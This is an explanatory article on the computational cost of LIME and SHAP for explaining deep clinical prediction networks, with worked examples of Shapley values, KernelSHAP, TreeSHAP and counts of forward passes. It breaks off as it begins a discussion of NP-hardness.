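# Why LIME and SHAP become impractical for deep neural networks, and why clinical prediction turned to saliency methods

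## What it means to explain one prediction of a clinical neural network

A clinical prediction model takes data about a patient and returns a number, such as the probability that the patient will die in hospital or that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. With an older model such as logistic regression, a doctor can read off how much each measurement adds to the result. This isn't possible with a deep neural network, so researchers have built separate methods to explain its predictions, one patient at a time. The best known, LIME and SHAP, run the model many times on altered copies of the patient's data and infer from the changes in output which features mattered. This can take a long time on deep networks with thousands of inputs, and some researchers doubt that a network's behaviour on altered data is good evidence of its behaviour on real patients. Many people working with clinical networks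 have therefore turned to saliency methods, which compute each feature's importance from the network's derivatives in a few runs.

How much the slowness matters depends on the size of the input and on who wants the explanation.

### What goes into the network

The smallest clinical inputs are tables, with one row per patient and columns such as age, sex, smoking and blood pressure. *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for postoperative surgical site infection prediction* found that models predicting infection after surgery used a median of 22 predictors, with a range of 5 to 56, among those whose developers reported a number. *Prediction models for post-induction hypotension in patients undergoing general anesthesia*, a review of 50 models that predict low blood pressure at the start of anaesthesia, found a median of 7.

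Patient sequences are much larger. *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2019) defines a standard intensive-care task, predicting death in hospital from the first 48 hours of a stay. It uses 17 variables, including heart rate, glucose and oxygen saturation, which makes 816 hourly readings. The network receives 76 numbers an hour, or 3,648 in all, because each categorical variable becomes several yes-or-no inputs and each of the 17 variables also gets a flag that shows whether staff measured it in that hour or the software filled in a value. An explanation of the same prediction could thus have 17, 816 or 3,648 parts, depending on what the researcher counts as a feature.

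The other common kind of sequence is the coded history in an electronic health record (EHR), where each diagnosis, drug or test result is one code in a long list. *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale* (Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 1.29 million patients in New York, with an average of 474 codes per patient over a median of 21 visits. Newer models take in more codes or events. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) keeps up to 2,048 of a patient's most recent events. *EHR-MPC* (2026), a study of sepsis treatment, uses hospital records with a median of 20,232 codes per patient, about 90 per cent of them vital signs and laboratory results.

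Images are larger still. A chest X-ray shrunk to 224 by 224, a common size, has 50,176 pixels. Pathology slides are so big that software first cuts them into square tiles. In *A whole-slide foundation model for digital pathology from real-world data*, Xu, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) collected 1.38 billion tiles from 171,189 slides, or about 8,100 per slide. Their largest slide had 70,121 tiles. Each tile is an image of 256 by 256 pixels.

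### Forward and backward passes

A deep network does simple arithmetic in many successive layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and passes on the total, often after replacing a negative total with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the known outcomes of past patients. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

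A toy network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, and two units is enough to show what goes on:

score = 2 × max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) − max(0, *a* − *b*)

For a patient with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, both units come to 0.5 and the score is 0.5. A backward pass goes through the same layers in reverse, applying the chain rule at each one, and gives the derivative of the score with respect to each input, meaning how fast the score would change if that input moved a little. For this patient the derivative is 1 for *a* and 3 for *b*. For another patient, with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5, the weights are the same but both units and both derivatives are zero, so a small change in either input makes no difference to the score.

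Saliency methods are fast because a single backward pass gives the derivatives for all the inputs, whether there are two or fifty thousand.

The example also shows why nobody can read the weights as reasons. In a logistic regression, the same coefficient multiplies age for every patient. In the toy network, *a* acts through two units with opposite effects, and whether each unit is active also depends on *b*. Real networks repeat this over many layers. The pneumonia network in Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, had 6,963,081 parameters. Under medical guidelines, developers of a prediction model should report its coefficients, a kind of openness that Zech and colleagues consider fundamentally incompatible with deep learning.

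### Attributions and baselines

Researchers instead offer an attribution, which is a set of numbers measuring how much each input feature contributed to one prediction. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2021) defines this formally. The network takes features *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and produces several outputs, and the method assigns each feature *x*ᵢ a contribution *R*ᵢ to the output of interest, such as the one for pneumonia. A positive *R*ᵢ means that the feature raised the output, and a negative one means that it lowered it. For an image, the contributions usually appear as a heatmap laid over the picture.

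This definition is incomplete, because a contribution makes sense only in comparison with something. Many methods therefore explain the prediction relative to a reference input, called a baseline. Suppose the baseline for the toy network is *a* = 0 and *b* = 0, where the score is 0. The patient with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5 scores 0.5, so there is 0.5 to divide between the two features. If *a* changes to the patient's value first, the score falls to −1, and changing *b* then raises it to 0.5, so *a* contributes −1 and *b* contributes 1.5. If *b* changes first, the score stays at 0, and changing *a* then raises it to 0.5, so *a* contributes 0.5 and *b* contributes 0. Even the sign of *a*'s contribution depends on the order, and nothing in the network makes one order more correct than the other. LIME, SHAP and the various saliency methods use different rules to assign contributions, which is one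 reason they can disagree about the same patient even when none of them has a bug.

The user also has to choose a baseline. Jin and colleagues note that users often set it to zero, but what zero means depends on the data. Harutyunyan and colleagues subtract the mean from each numerical variable, so zero in their data stands for the average reading in intensive care, which is that of a rather sick person. They also list "normal" values for filling gaps, such as a temperature of 36.6 degrees and a blood pH of 7.4, and these would make an equally natural baseline. An attribution measured against the average explains why this patient is at higher risk than others on the unit, while one measured against the normal values explains why the patient is at higher risk than someone who is stable. A doctor who does not know which baseline the software uses could easily mistake one explanation for the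 other.

### Describing the model and convincing the doctor

Zech and colleagues studied pneumonia networks on X-rays from several American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2 per cent of the images were positive for pneumonia, against 1.2 per cent at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network could therefore score well by recognising the hospital instead of pneumonia. Ranking the images by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861, where chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.815 at a third hospital system. Zech and colleagues also built a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images. Its heatmaps were bright in the corners, over the metal token that technicians place on the patient.

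That network's task was to name the hospital, so its heatmaps are only indirect evidence about diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found the same fault in networks that detect COVID-19. The networks' heatmaps often highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body, and the style of these markers differed between the sources of the positive and negative images. The researchers then swapped markers between a positive and a negative image. A marker in the style common among positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect.

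A radiologist would say that such a heatmap made no medical sense, but it described the network correctly, and the swaps are good evidence of that. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. The marker heatmap was faithful but implausible. A heatmap that covered only the lungs would have been plausible, but it would have misrepresented that network and hidden the fault. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone acts on it, and they give the example of a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending.

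A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a text model's predictions by highlighting random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would make better decisions, although the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

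Doctors cannot be relied on to check whether an explanation is faithful because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who could judge this would already understand the model. Researchers use indirect tests instead. A common one erases the features with the highest attributions and measures how much the output changes, and the marker swap is a test of the same kind. These tests rest on assumptions. One that Jacovi and Goldberg identify is that the parts of the input contribute independently of each other, which is untrue of the toy network above. Six years later, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because different tests can lead to different verdicts. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model loses something,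 so the practical question is whether it is faithful enough for a given model and use.

### Who wants attributions

A clinician wants an explanation of the prediction for a particular patient. Jin and colleagues say the clinician uses it to decide whether to accept the model's advice. *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2023) adds that clinicians need to justify their decisions to colleagues and patients. Whether attributions help them do so is a separate question. The clinician needs one explanation and can wait some seconds for it, which limits how much computation a method can use.

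A developer has different needs. One heatmap with a bright corner might be a fluke, so the developer wants to know how often the network relies on the marker, and for which patients. According to Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, explanation methods must therefore handle hundreds of thousands of patients and millions of clinical events. They estimate that SHAP would need 300 hours to explain the predictions for all 137,778 patients in their mortality data, or about eight seconds per patient. Few clinicians would mind waiting eight seconds, but the developer would wait twelve and a half days for one network and one task, and would have to repeat the whole computation after retraining the network. Models that predict continuously require even more computation. In one task from Harutyunyan and colleagues, the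 network estimates every hour whether the patient will die within the next day, and the test data alone contain 523,208 predictions.

But a developer does not always need to explain every case. Fan and colleagues themselves compared their methods on about 1,000 randomly selected samples per task. At eight seconds each, explaining those samples takes a little over two hours. A sample of that size would very probably expose a fault as common as the hospital marker. It would be much less likely to expose a fault that affects one patient in several thousand, or only a small group that the sample might miss. So how much the computing time matters depends partly on which faults the developer is looking for.

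Regulators also have an interest in explanations, mostly on the clinician's behalf. In the United States, some decision-support software is not regulated as a medical device if it meets certain conditions. One condition, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, is that the software must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. An attribution is one possible way to show that basis, though the condition does not mention attributions. Mesinovic and colleagues report that lawyers disagree over whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

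Researchers disagree about which of these methods to use. Some use LIME and SHAP because both work on any model and SHAP's division of credit among the inputs follows from a few stated principles. Others prefer saliency methods, which need only a few passes through the network however many inputs it has. A third group wants to keep the Shapley values that SHAP estimates and has looked for faster ways to compute them. Still others would not rely on any of these attributions when a patient's care is at stake, because fast and slow methods alike can misrepresent how the network reached its prediction.

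## The case for LIME and SHAP

LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) both came out of the University of Washington. Both rely only on a model's outputs for altered copies of a patient's data, so they work the same way on a neural network, a set of decision trees or a logistic regression. LIME turns those outputs into attributions by fitting a simple model to them, while SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing credit.

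### LIME

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). They argued that anyone who acts on a prediction has to decide whether to trust it, and that a good test score is not enough to justify that trust. One of their examples is a dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the outcome. A model can score well on such data by using the ID number. Nobody would notice this from the predictions alone, but an explanation that listed the ID number as a reason would reveal it. In another example, a doctor uses software that predicts flu and shows sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor knows enough medicine to judge whether these reasons are sensible.

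Ribeiro and colleagues only try to describe how a large model behaves close to one patient, because no short list of symptoms could describe everything the model does. A simple linear model may describe a complicated one well within a small neighbourhood, just as a curve looks nearly straight over a short enough stretch.

Take a chest X-ray as an example. LIME first divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, because a person can make sense of a patch but not of a single pixel. (For text, the parts are words.) It then makes an altered copy, choosing at random how many patches to keep and which ones, and greys out the rest. It runs the network on this copy, records the output, and repeats the process thousands of times. Each copy gets a weight that depends on how close it is to the original:

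weight = exp(−*D*² / σ²)

Here *D* is the distance between the copy and the original, and the setting σ controls how fast the weight falls as *D* grows. A copy with two patches missing gets much more weight than one with most of the image missing.

LIME now has a table with one row per copy, in which ones and zeros record which patches were visible and the last column holds the network's output. LIME uses the lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, to pick out a few patches, and then fits an ordinary weighted regression to those patches alone. The coefficients from this second regression are the attributions. If a patch over the left lung has a coefficient of 0.2, then among copies that resemble the original, showing that patch raised the predicted probability by about 0.2.

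Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME recovers a model's real reasons by using models whose reasons they already knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify product reviews, limited each to at most ten words per prediction, and counted how many of those words LIME found. On average, it found more than 90 per cent. This is good evidence that LIME works on simple models, but the test can't be repeated on a deep network because its true reasons aren't known.

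They also tested whether explanations help people spot a bad model. They deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow, much as the pneumonia networks described earlier could learn to detect the hospital. The researchers showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The increase in mentions of snow is large, although the same students answered both times and being asked again may have been a hint.

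Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME can fail. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro" because of the colour of the whole image, a list of image patches cannot explain the prediction. A model may also be too irregular for any linear model to approximate, even for inputs very similar to the patient's data. LIME can at least measure how well the linear model matches the network's outputs on the altered copies, and show the user when the match is poor.

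### The Shapley value

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) starts from the problem we saw in the toy network, where the credit each feature received depended on which one changed first. Lloyd Shapley addressed the same problem in 1953, in a theory of how cooperating players should share their joint earnings. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate the theory with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is a weighted average of how much the profit changes when that person joins each possible group of colleagues. When SHAP explains a prediction, the features are the employees and the model's output is the profit.

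The formula for feature *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

φᵢ is the attribution for feature *i*, and *n* is the number of features. *S* is a coalition, a set of features that keep the patient's values while the others are replaced, and |*S*| is its size. The sum runs over every coalition that leaves out *i*, including the empty one. *v*(*S*) is the change in the model's output from the baseline when only the features in *S* have the patient's values, so the second bracket is the change from adding *i* to the coalition. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, the number of orders in which three features can be added. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore a feature's average contribution over all orders.

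Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from two yes-or-no factors, *A* and *B*:

risk = 0.1 + 0.2*A* + 0.1*B* + 0.3*AB*

The last term applies only when both factors are present. The patient has both, so the risk is 0.7, and the baseline patient has neither, so the risk is 0.1. The rise to explain is 0.6.

| Order | *A* adds | *B* adds |
|---|---|---|
| *A* first, then *B* | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| *B* first, then *A* | 0.5 | 0.1 |
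| Average | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The Shapley values are 0.35 and 0.25, which sum to 0.6. The same calculation for the toy network gives −0.25 for *a* and 0.75 for *b*. The sign of *a*'s contribution had depended on the order, and averaging over the orders makes it negative.

Averaging may look like an arbitrary compromise. The argument for it is that no other rule has all of the following properties:

- **Efficiency:** the attributions sum to the change in output.
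- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every coalition get equal credit.
- **Null player:** a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if a model is the sum of two models, a feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions in the two.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, outline the proof, and the risk model is small enough to work through it. By additivity, each term of the model can be explained separately. The term 0.2*A* doesn't involve *B*, so *A* gets the whole 0.2 and *B* gets nothing. Likewise, *B* gets the whole 0.1 from its own term. *A* and *B* play identical roles in 0.3*AB*, so each must get 0.15. The totals are 0.35 for *A* and 0.25 for *B*, and no step allowed any other value. The coalition values of any model, with any number of features, can be split into terms of this kind.

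These properties determine how to divide the credit, but not what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey stress that *v* is a separate choice, and a different *v* gives different Shapley values for the same patient and model. The attributions also don't show whether the two factors interact. A model with risk 0.1 + 0.35*A* + 0.25*B*, which has no interaction, would give this patient the same explanation.

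### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017) connected Shapley's rule to LIME in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They observed that six existing explanation methods, including LIME, all describe a prediction as a starting value plus one number for each feature that is present. They then proved that, once it is settled what it means for a feature to be absent, only the Shapley values give an explanation of this form with three properties. The starting value and the attributions must add up to the model's output, and a missing feature must get zero. The third property, which they call consistency, is that a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every coalition.

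LIME doesn't generally have these properties, because its developers chose its weights by rule of thumb. Suppose that, for the risk model, LIME gives the patient's own data a weight of 1, a copy with one factor switched off a weight of 0.5, and a copy with both switched off a weight of 0.25. The best-fitting linear model then has coefficients of 0.4 for *A* and 0.3 for *B*, which sum to 0.7, although the risk rose by only 0.6. A narrower neighbourhood would push the coefficients towards 0.5 and 0.4, and their sum even further above 0.6.

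Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights would make LIME's regression produce the Shapley values. For a coalition of *k* features out of *n*, the weight is:

weight = (*n* − 1) / [ *C*(*n*, *k*) × *k* × (*n* − *k*) ]

*C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of coalitions of that size. KernelSHAP is the regression with these weights and no penalty for complexity, and it gives the exact Shapley values if it includes every coalition.

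SHAP's weights look odd beside LIME's. With ten features, a coalition of one feature has a weight of 0.1, a coalition of five about 0.0014, and a coalition of nine 0.1 again. LIME would give the coalition of one the lowest weight of these three, since it is the least like the patient. The intuition for SHAP's weights, according to the documentation of Alibi, a software library for explaining models, is that we learn most about a feature by removing it alone or by removing everything else. For the empty and full coalitions, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite, so in practice the fitted model has to match the real one exactly at the baseline and at the patient.

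In the risk example, these two conditions fix the starting value at 0.1 and make the attributions sum to 0.6. Only the coalitions with a single factor remain, and they have equal weights. *A* alone raises the risk by 0.2 and *B* alone by 0.1, a total that is 0.3 short of 0.6. Least squares splits the shortfall evenly, so the attributions are again 0.35 for *A* and 0.25 for *B*.

The number of coalitions doubles with each extra feature. The blood-pressure models mentioned earlier had a median of 7 predictors, which makes 128 coalitions, few enough for software to try them all. Sarpong and Commey regard exact calculation as generally infeasible above about 20 features. KernelSHAP therefore runs the model on a sample of coalitions and estimates the rest through the regression. Lundberg and Lee tested it on two decision trees, one using all 10 of its features and the other using 3 out of 100.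 It reached accurate estimates with fewer runs of the model than earlier methods of sampling Shapley values.

According to its documentation, SHAP by default samples 2,048 coalitions plus two for every feature, or 2,082 for a model with 17 variables. Since version 0.47.0, the software has also kept only ten features by default. It assigns zero to any others, even if the model uses them, so an explanation made with the default settings can differ from the one the proofs support.

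### What the background set does

Most models can't accept a record with missing values, so KernelSHAP fills the gaps with values from a background set, a sample of real records. For each coalition, the software fills the gaps from every record in the set, runs the model on each result and averages the outputs. The attributions then explain the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction for the background set. R Documentation's *kernelshap* page recommends a background set of 50 to 500 rows from the training data. For large problems, SHAP's documentation suggests a single reference record or a summary of the data instead. If the single record is all zeros, switching a feature off means setting it to zero.

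The choice of background set can change which feature ranks first. In the risk example, the baseline patient had neither factor. Suppose the background set has two patients, one with neither factor and one with *A* only. Relative to the first, *A* gets 0.35 and *B* gets 0.25. Relative to the second, who also has *A*, *B* gets all the credit, 0.4. As Chen and colleagues note, using a background set averages over such comparisons. The averages are 0.175 for *A* and 0.325 for *B*, so *B* now ranks first, although neither the model nor the patient has changed.

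As with a single baseline, the researcher should choose the background set to suit the question. But even a well-chosen set can produce unlikely patients when features are correlated, because this method fills in the missing features without regard to the known ones.

### TreeSHAP

The most popular models for tabular data are collections of decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a patient, such as whether lactate is above a certain level, that ends at a leaf, which holds a number. Random forests average the numbers from many trees, and gradient-boosted trees, built with software such as XGBoost and LightGBM, add up the numbers from many small ones.

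*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) showed how to calculate exact Shapley values for tree ensembles quickly. The slow method sends the patient down the tree once for every coalition of features, which takes 2ⁿ trips for *n* features. When a branch point tests a feature in the coalition, the patient's own value decides the branch. When it tests an absent feature, the calculation follows both branches and weights each by the share of training patients who went that way. TreeSHAP handles all the coalitions in one trip by tracking the proportion of coalitions of each size that would reach each branch, which is all the Shapley formula requires. Because Shapley values are additive, it can then sum the results for separate trees.

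The work for each leaf now grows with the square of the tree's depth instead of doubling with every feature. For 100 features and trees of depth 10, this reduces a factor of about 10³⁰ to 100. Lundberg and colleagues could explain a prediction from a model with 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds.

They also showed why consistency matters, using two small trees that predict a disease score. In the first, the score is 80 if the patient has both fever and cough, and otherwise 0. The second is the same except that a cough adds 10 points, so cough matters more than fever. An older method credits each feature with the change in the average score when the tree splits on that feature. Because the second tree splits on cough first, this method gives 40 points to fever and only 25 to cough. The Shapley values are 30 for fever and 35 for cough.

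The researchers also showed the first tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60-point rise above the average score between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the Shapley values. The participants could see the whole model, so the study tests whether Shapley's rule matches ordinary ideas about credit. It doesn't show whether a doctor who sees only the attributions would understand a much larger model.

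Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, applied the method to three medical datasets: deaths among 14,407 people over twenty years, the progression of chronic kidney disease in 3,939 patients, and the length of 147,000 hospital procedures. Gradient-boosted trees predicted better than both neural networks and linear models on all three, so using the models that were easiest to explain did not reduce accuracy. By examining the explanations for all patients together, the researchers found rare risk factors for death that had a large effect, and identified which features were making a hospital's model less accurate over time.

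Their software can also report interactions separately, which addresses one objection to giving each feature a single number. In the risk example, it would show 0.2 for *A* alone, 0.1 for *B* alone and 0.3 for their interaction, split equally between the two features.

### Why SHAP became the usual choice for clinical tables

For a hospital, the most practical argument for LIME and SHAP may be that they don't need access to the model's internals. A hospital that buys a prediction model may only be able to submit records and read the scores, which is enough for KernelSHAP. Saliency methods need derivatives, which a supplier may not provide. Decision trees have no useful derivatives, because their output stays flat and then jumps.

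Researchers can therefore also explain very different models in the same terms, which can matter when they choose between them. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two versions of a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first was right 94.0 per cent of the time on test data, and the second, trained without many of the words that would not be useful elsewhere, was right 88.6 per cent of the time. On newly collected web pages, the first scored 57.3 per cent and the second 69.0 per cent. The first had relied on words such as "Posting", which appears in message headers. Members of the public who saw explanations of both versions were good at picking the one that would do better on new pages, even though it had the lower test score.

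In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) trained four types of model to identify people who had had a heart attack, using ten variables from 1,500 participants in the UK Biobank. The models were about equally accurate, but SHAP ranked the features differently from one model to another. Body mass index came last for the decision tree and the logistic regression, seventh for a support vector machine and third for the gradient-boosted trees. Salih and colleagues treat this as a reason for caution, and it is certainly a reason not to read SHAP values as facts about heart disease. But models can reach the same accuracy in different ways, and a faithful explanation ought to differ when they do.

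SHAP's axioms set it apart from LIME. A researcher who uses LIME has to defend the width of the neighbourhood. With SHAP, the rule for dividing the credit follows from properties that most people would accept, so the researcher only has to defend what it means for a feature to be absent. SHAP values are also easy to present. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a patient whose risk is 15 per cent when the average is 10. Age adds 2 points, blood pressure adds 4 and current medication subtracts 1. They write that researchers often consider SHAP the "gold standard" for explaining individual predictions.

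SHAP's theoretical advantages require little extra computation on tabular data. The models that predict best on such data are often trees, for which TreeSHAP computes exact values in a fraction of a second, through software that many researchers already use. Researchers can use the same values to explain one patient's prediction, rank features across all patients and plot how predicted risk changes with a measurement. *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research* (Caterson, Lewin and Williamson, 2024) reviewed 76 studies of tabular patient records and found SHAP in 63 of them. Gradient-boosted trees and random forests were the most common models. The review covered only studies that used methods applicable to any model, which excludes saliency methods, so the figure shows only that SHAP was used more often than LIME and its other direct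 rivals. Caterson and colleagues think SHAP is popular because of its theoretical basis and range of uses, although they found that researchers seldom gave reasons for choosing it.

More recent reviews report similar results. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* found 22 studies that used explanation methods, 21 with SHAP and one with LIME. SHAP was also the most common method among the 64 studies with explanations in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a review of sepsis models.

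Only part of this benefit extends to deep networks. The axioms apply to any model, but TreeSHAP works only on trees. Researchers who want Shapley values for a network have to run KernelSHAP, which requires many forward passes, or use approximations designed for networks, such as DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP.

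## The case that LIME and SHAP cost too much for deep networks

LIME and KernelSHAP use most of their compute to run the model, so we can estimate their total compute by counting forward passes. Computing exact Shapley values can take far more passes than estimating them, and people who complain about SHAP's compute requirements often confuse the two.

### Exact values and sampled values

To calculate exact Shapley values without using a model's internal structure, a method has to run the model on all 2ⁿ coalitions of its *n* features. There are 1,048,576 coalitions for 20 features and about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ for 60. At a million forward passes a second, 20 features would take about a second and 60 would take about 36,500 years. Software therefore limits exact calculation to small numbers of features. According to R Documentation, the *kernelshap* package calculates exact values by default for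 up to 8 features, and beyond that combines some exact calculation with sampling.

People often conclude that SHAP takes exponential time, but this is true only of the exact calculation. Fah, Bohn and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing machine learning classifier models in discriminating cognitively unimpaired older adults*, keep the two apart. They note that the time for the full formula grows exponentially with the number of features, and that they used approximations for this reason. KernelSHAP runs the model on as many coalitions as the user asks for, whether there are 20 features or 20,000:

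forward passes = coalitions sampled × background records

The running time is roughly the number of passes multiplied by the time for one pass. Neither factor has to double when the model gains a feature.

Sampling fewer coalitions makes the estimate less accurate. The error of an estimate from a random sample falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many coalitions, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

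Sampling can greatly reduce the number of passes, even with a simpler method than KernelSHAP. To estimate one feature's Shapley value, this method picks a background record at random, changes its features to the patient's values one at a time in a random order, and records how much the output changes at that feature's turn. The average change approaches the Shapley value as the process is repeated with new random records and orders. If the output is a probability, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, guarantees that about 74,000 orders are enough to come within 0.01 of the true value with 95 per cent confidence. Each order takes two passes, so the estimate needs about 150,000 passes, however many features the model has. An exact calculation for a model with 60 features would need about 10¹⁸.

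But an error of 0.01 may be far too large. If 3,648 inputs together raise a patient's risk by 0.3, the average attribution is about 0.00008, and an error of 0.01 would obscure nearly all the attributions. With 17 variables, the average would be about 0.018, and the same error might be tolerable. Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 would take this method 10,000 times as many passes. KernelSHAP uses its passes more efficiently, because each coalition provides information about all the features at once, but its error also falls only with the square root of the number of passes. So SHAP does need more computation when there are many inputs, because small attributions require precise estimates.

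### One patient in intensive care

The intensive-care task described earlier uses the first 48 hours of a stay and gives the network 3,648 inputs. For this many inputs, SHAP samples 9,344 coalitions by default. Each coalition is a subset of features and is evaluated once per background record, so explaining one patient with 100 background records takes 934,400 forward passes. SHAP's documentation describes the setting as the number of times to re-evaluate the model, which could be misread as 9,344 passes in total, but the setting counts subsets of features, according to Alibi's clearer documentation of the same algorithm.

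This takes about a minute and a half if the network needs 0.1 milliseconds per record, 16 minutes if it needs one millisecond, and 2.6 hours if it needs ten. Memory can also run short, because the altered copies fill about 27 gigabytes if the software holds them all at once as 8-byte numbers.

Even after this much computation, the explanation is rather rough. The regression estimates 3,648 attributions from 9,344 coalitions, or fewer than three coalitions per attribution, whereas a model with 17 variables would get more than 120 for each. With the software's default limit of ten features, this patient's explanation would have ten nonzero values and 3,638 zeros.

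Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022) report in *Feature Importance for Time Series Data* that KernelSHAP becomes impossible to compute with long input windows. The weight of each coalition depends on how many coalitions of that size exist, and with 3,648 inputs this number can have more than a thousand digits. Ordinary computer arithmetic can't handle numbers beyond about 10³⁰⁸, so the weights round to zero. This looks more like a programming problem than a limit of the method, because the huge number cancels out when one adds the weights of all coalitions of the same size. Software can therefore pick a size first and then a random coalition of that size.

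LIME needs far fewer model passes than KernelSHAP, partly because it has no background set to average over. For tabular data, its software makes 5,000 altered copies of the patient's data by default and runs the model once on each. That is less than a hundredth of the passes KernelSHAP needs for the same patient. But LIME makes 5,000 copies whether the patient has 17 inputs or 3,648. With 3,648 inputs, there are only 1.4 copies per input, so LIME needs fewer passes here partly because it collects very little information about each input.

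Researchers with smaller networks often choose smaller samples. Gauthier, Tran-Dinh and Morilla (2023) used SHAP in *Plasma proteome dynamics of COVID-19 severity learnt by a graph convolutional network* to explain a neural network that predicted the severity of COVID-19 from up to 40 clinical variables. The network had 269,313 parameters, compared with nearly 7 million in the pneumonia network described earlier. They sampled 500 coalitions, about a quarter of the default, and used 50 background records, so each explanation took 25,000 passes through the network. They write that each explanation may take a few seconds, depending on the computer, and they repeated the process for 50 patients.

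The size of the background set can affect the amount of computation more than the number of features does. InterpretML's documentation page *Shapley Additive Explanations* runs KernelSHAP on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, with all 455 training patients as background. The software warns that this could be slow. At SHAP's default setting, this example would take slightly more passes through the model than explaining the 3,648-input network with 100 background records.

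| Explanation of one patient | Coalitions or copies | Background records | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 3,648 inputs | 5,000 | none | 5,000 |
| KernelSHAP, 3,648 inputs | 9,344 | 1 | 9,344 |
| KernelSHAP, up to 40 variables (Gauthier and colleagues) | 500 | 50 | 25,000 |
| Exact Shapley values, 17 variables | 131,072 | 1 | 131,072 |
| KernelSHAP, 3,648 inputs | 9,344 | 100 | 934,400 |
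| KernelSHAP, 30 features (InterpretML's data) | 2,108 | 455 | 959,140 |

Based on the table, a researcher could save time by replacing the 100 background records with a single reference patient. This divides the computation by 100 but also changes what the attributions measure.

The other way is to use fewer, larger features. If the researcher treats all 48 hours of each variable, such as heart rate, as one feature, only 17 features remain. Exact Shapley values against one reference patient then take 131,072 passes, far fewer than the default estimate takes for 3,648 inputs with 100 records. But the doctor then learns only that heart rate mattered, not at which hour.

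### Why exact values are hard to compute for networks

Several proofs show that no method can calculate exact SHAP values for every neural network as quickly as TreeSHAP does for trees, unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong.

The proofs compare SHAP with problems that computer scientists consider hard. One such problem is deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with the same total. It is easy to check a proposed division by adding up each group, but finding one may mean trying an enormous number of possibilities. The class NP consists of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. "Fast" here means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Most computer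 scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems.

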